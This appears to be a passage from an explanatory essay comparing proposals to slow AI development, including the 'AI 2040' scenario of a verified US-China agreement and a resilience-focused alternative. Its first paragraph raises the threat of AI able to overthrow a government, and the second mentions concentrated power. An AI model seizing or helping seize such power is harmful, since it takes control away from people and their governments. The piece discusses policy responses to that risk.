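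Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking privately, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If that is even roughly right, a six-year delay in deploying AI at insurers would be irrelevant to the most urgent problem.

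The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In this scenario, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029 and verify each other's compliance. The agreement postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies have to publish all their AI research, so dozens of others can catch up with the leaders. Rodriguez and Cox say the extra decade is for making advanced AI do what people intend, sharing its benefits, and keeping a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

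In this scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth is still "roughly doubling every year", and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan thus combines limited AI ability with very fast deployment, the reverse of what inertia produces. It could give safety researchers the years they need but leave workers and ordinary regulators with hardly any time to prepare.

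The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not expect the leading companies to slow down enough on their own. An international agreement is also hard to negotiate, and a government that suspects cheating has a strong reason to resume the race. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that whether to slow AI to prevent runaway self-improvement is the right debate to have.

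Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They put more weight on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A hospital that installs security updates within two days is safer whether AI improves slowly or quickly, and it can do so without an agreement between the United States and China.
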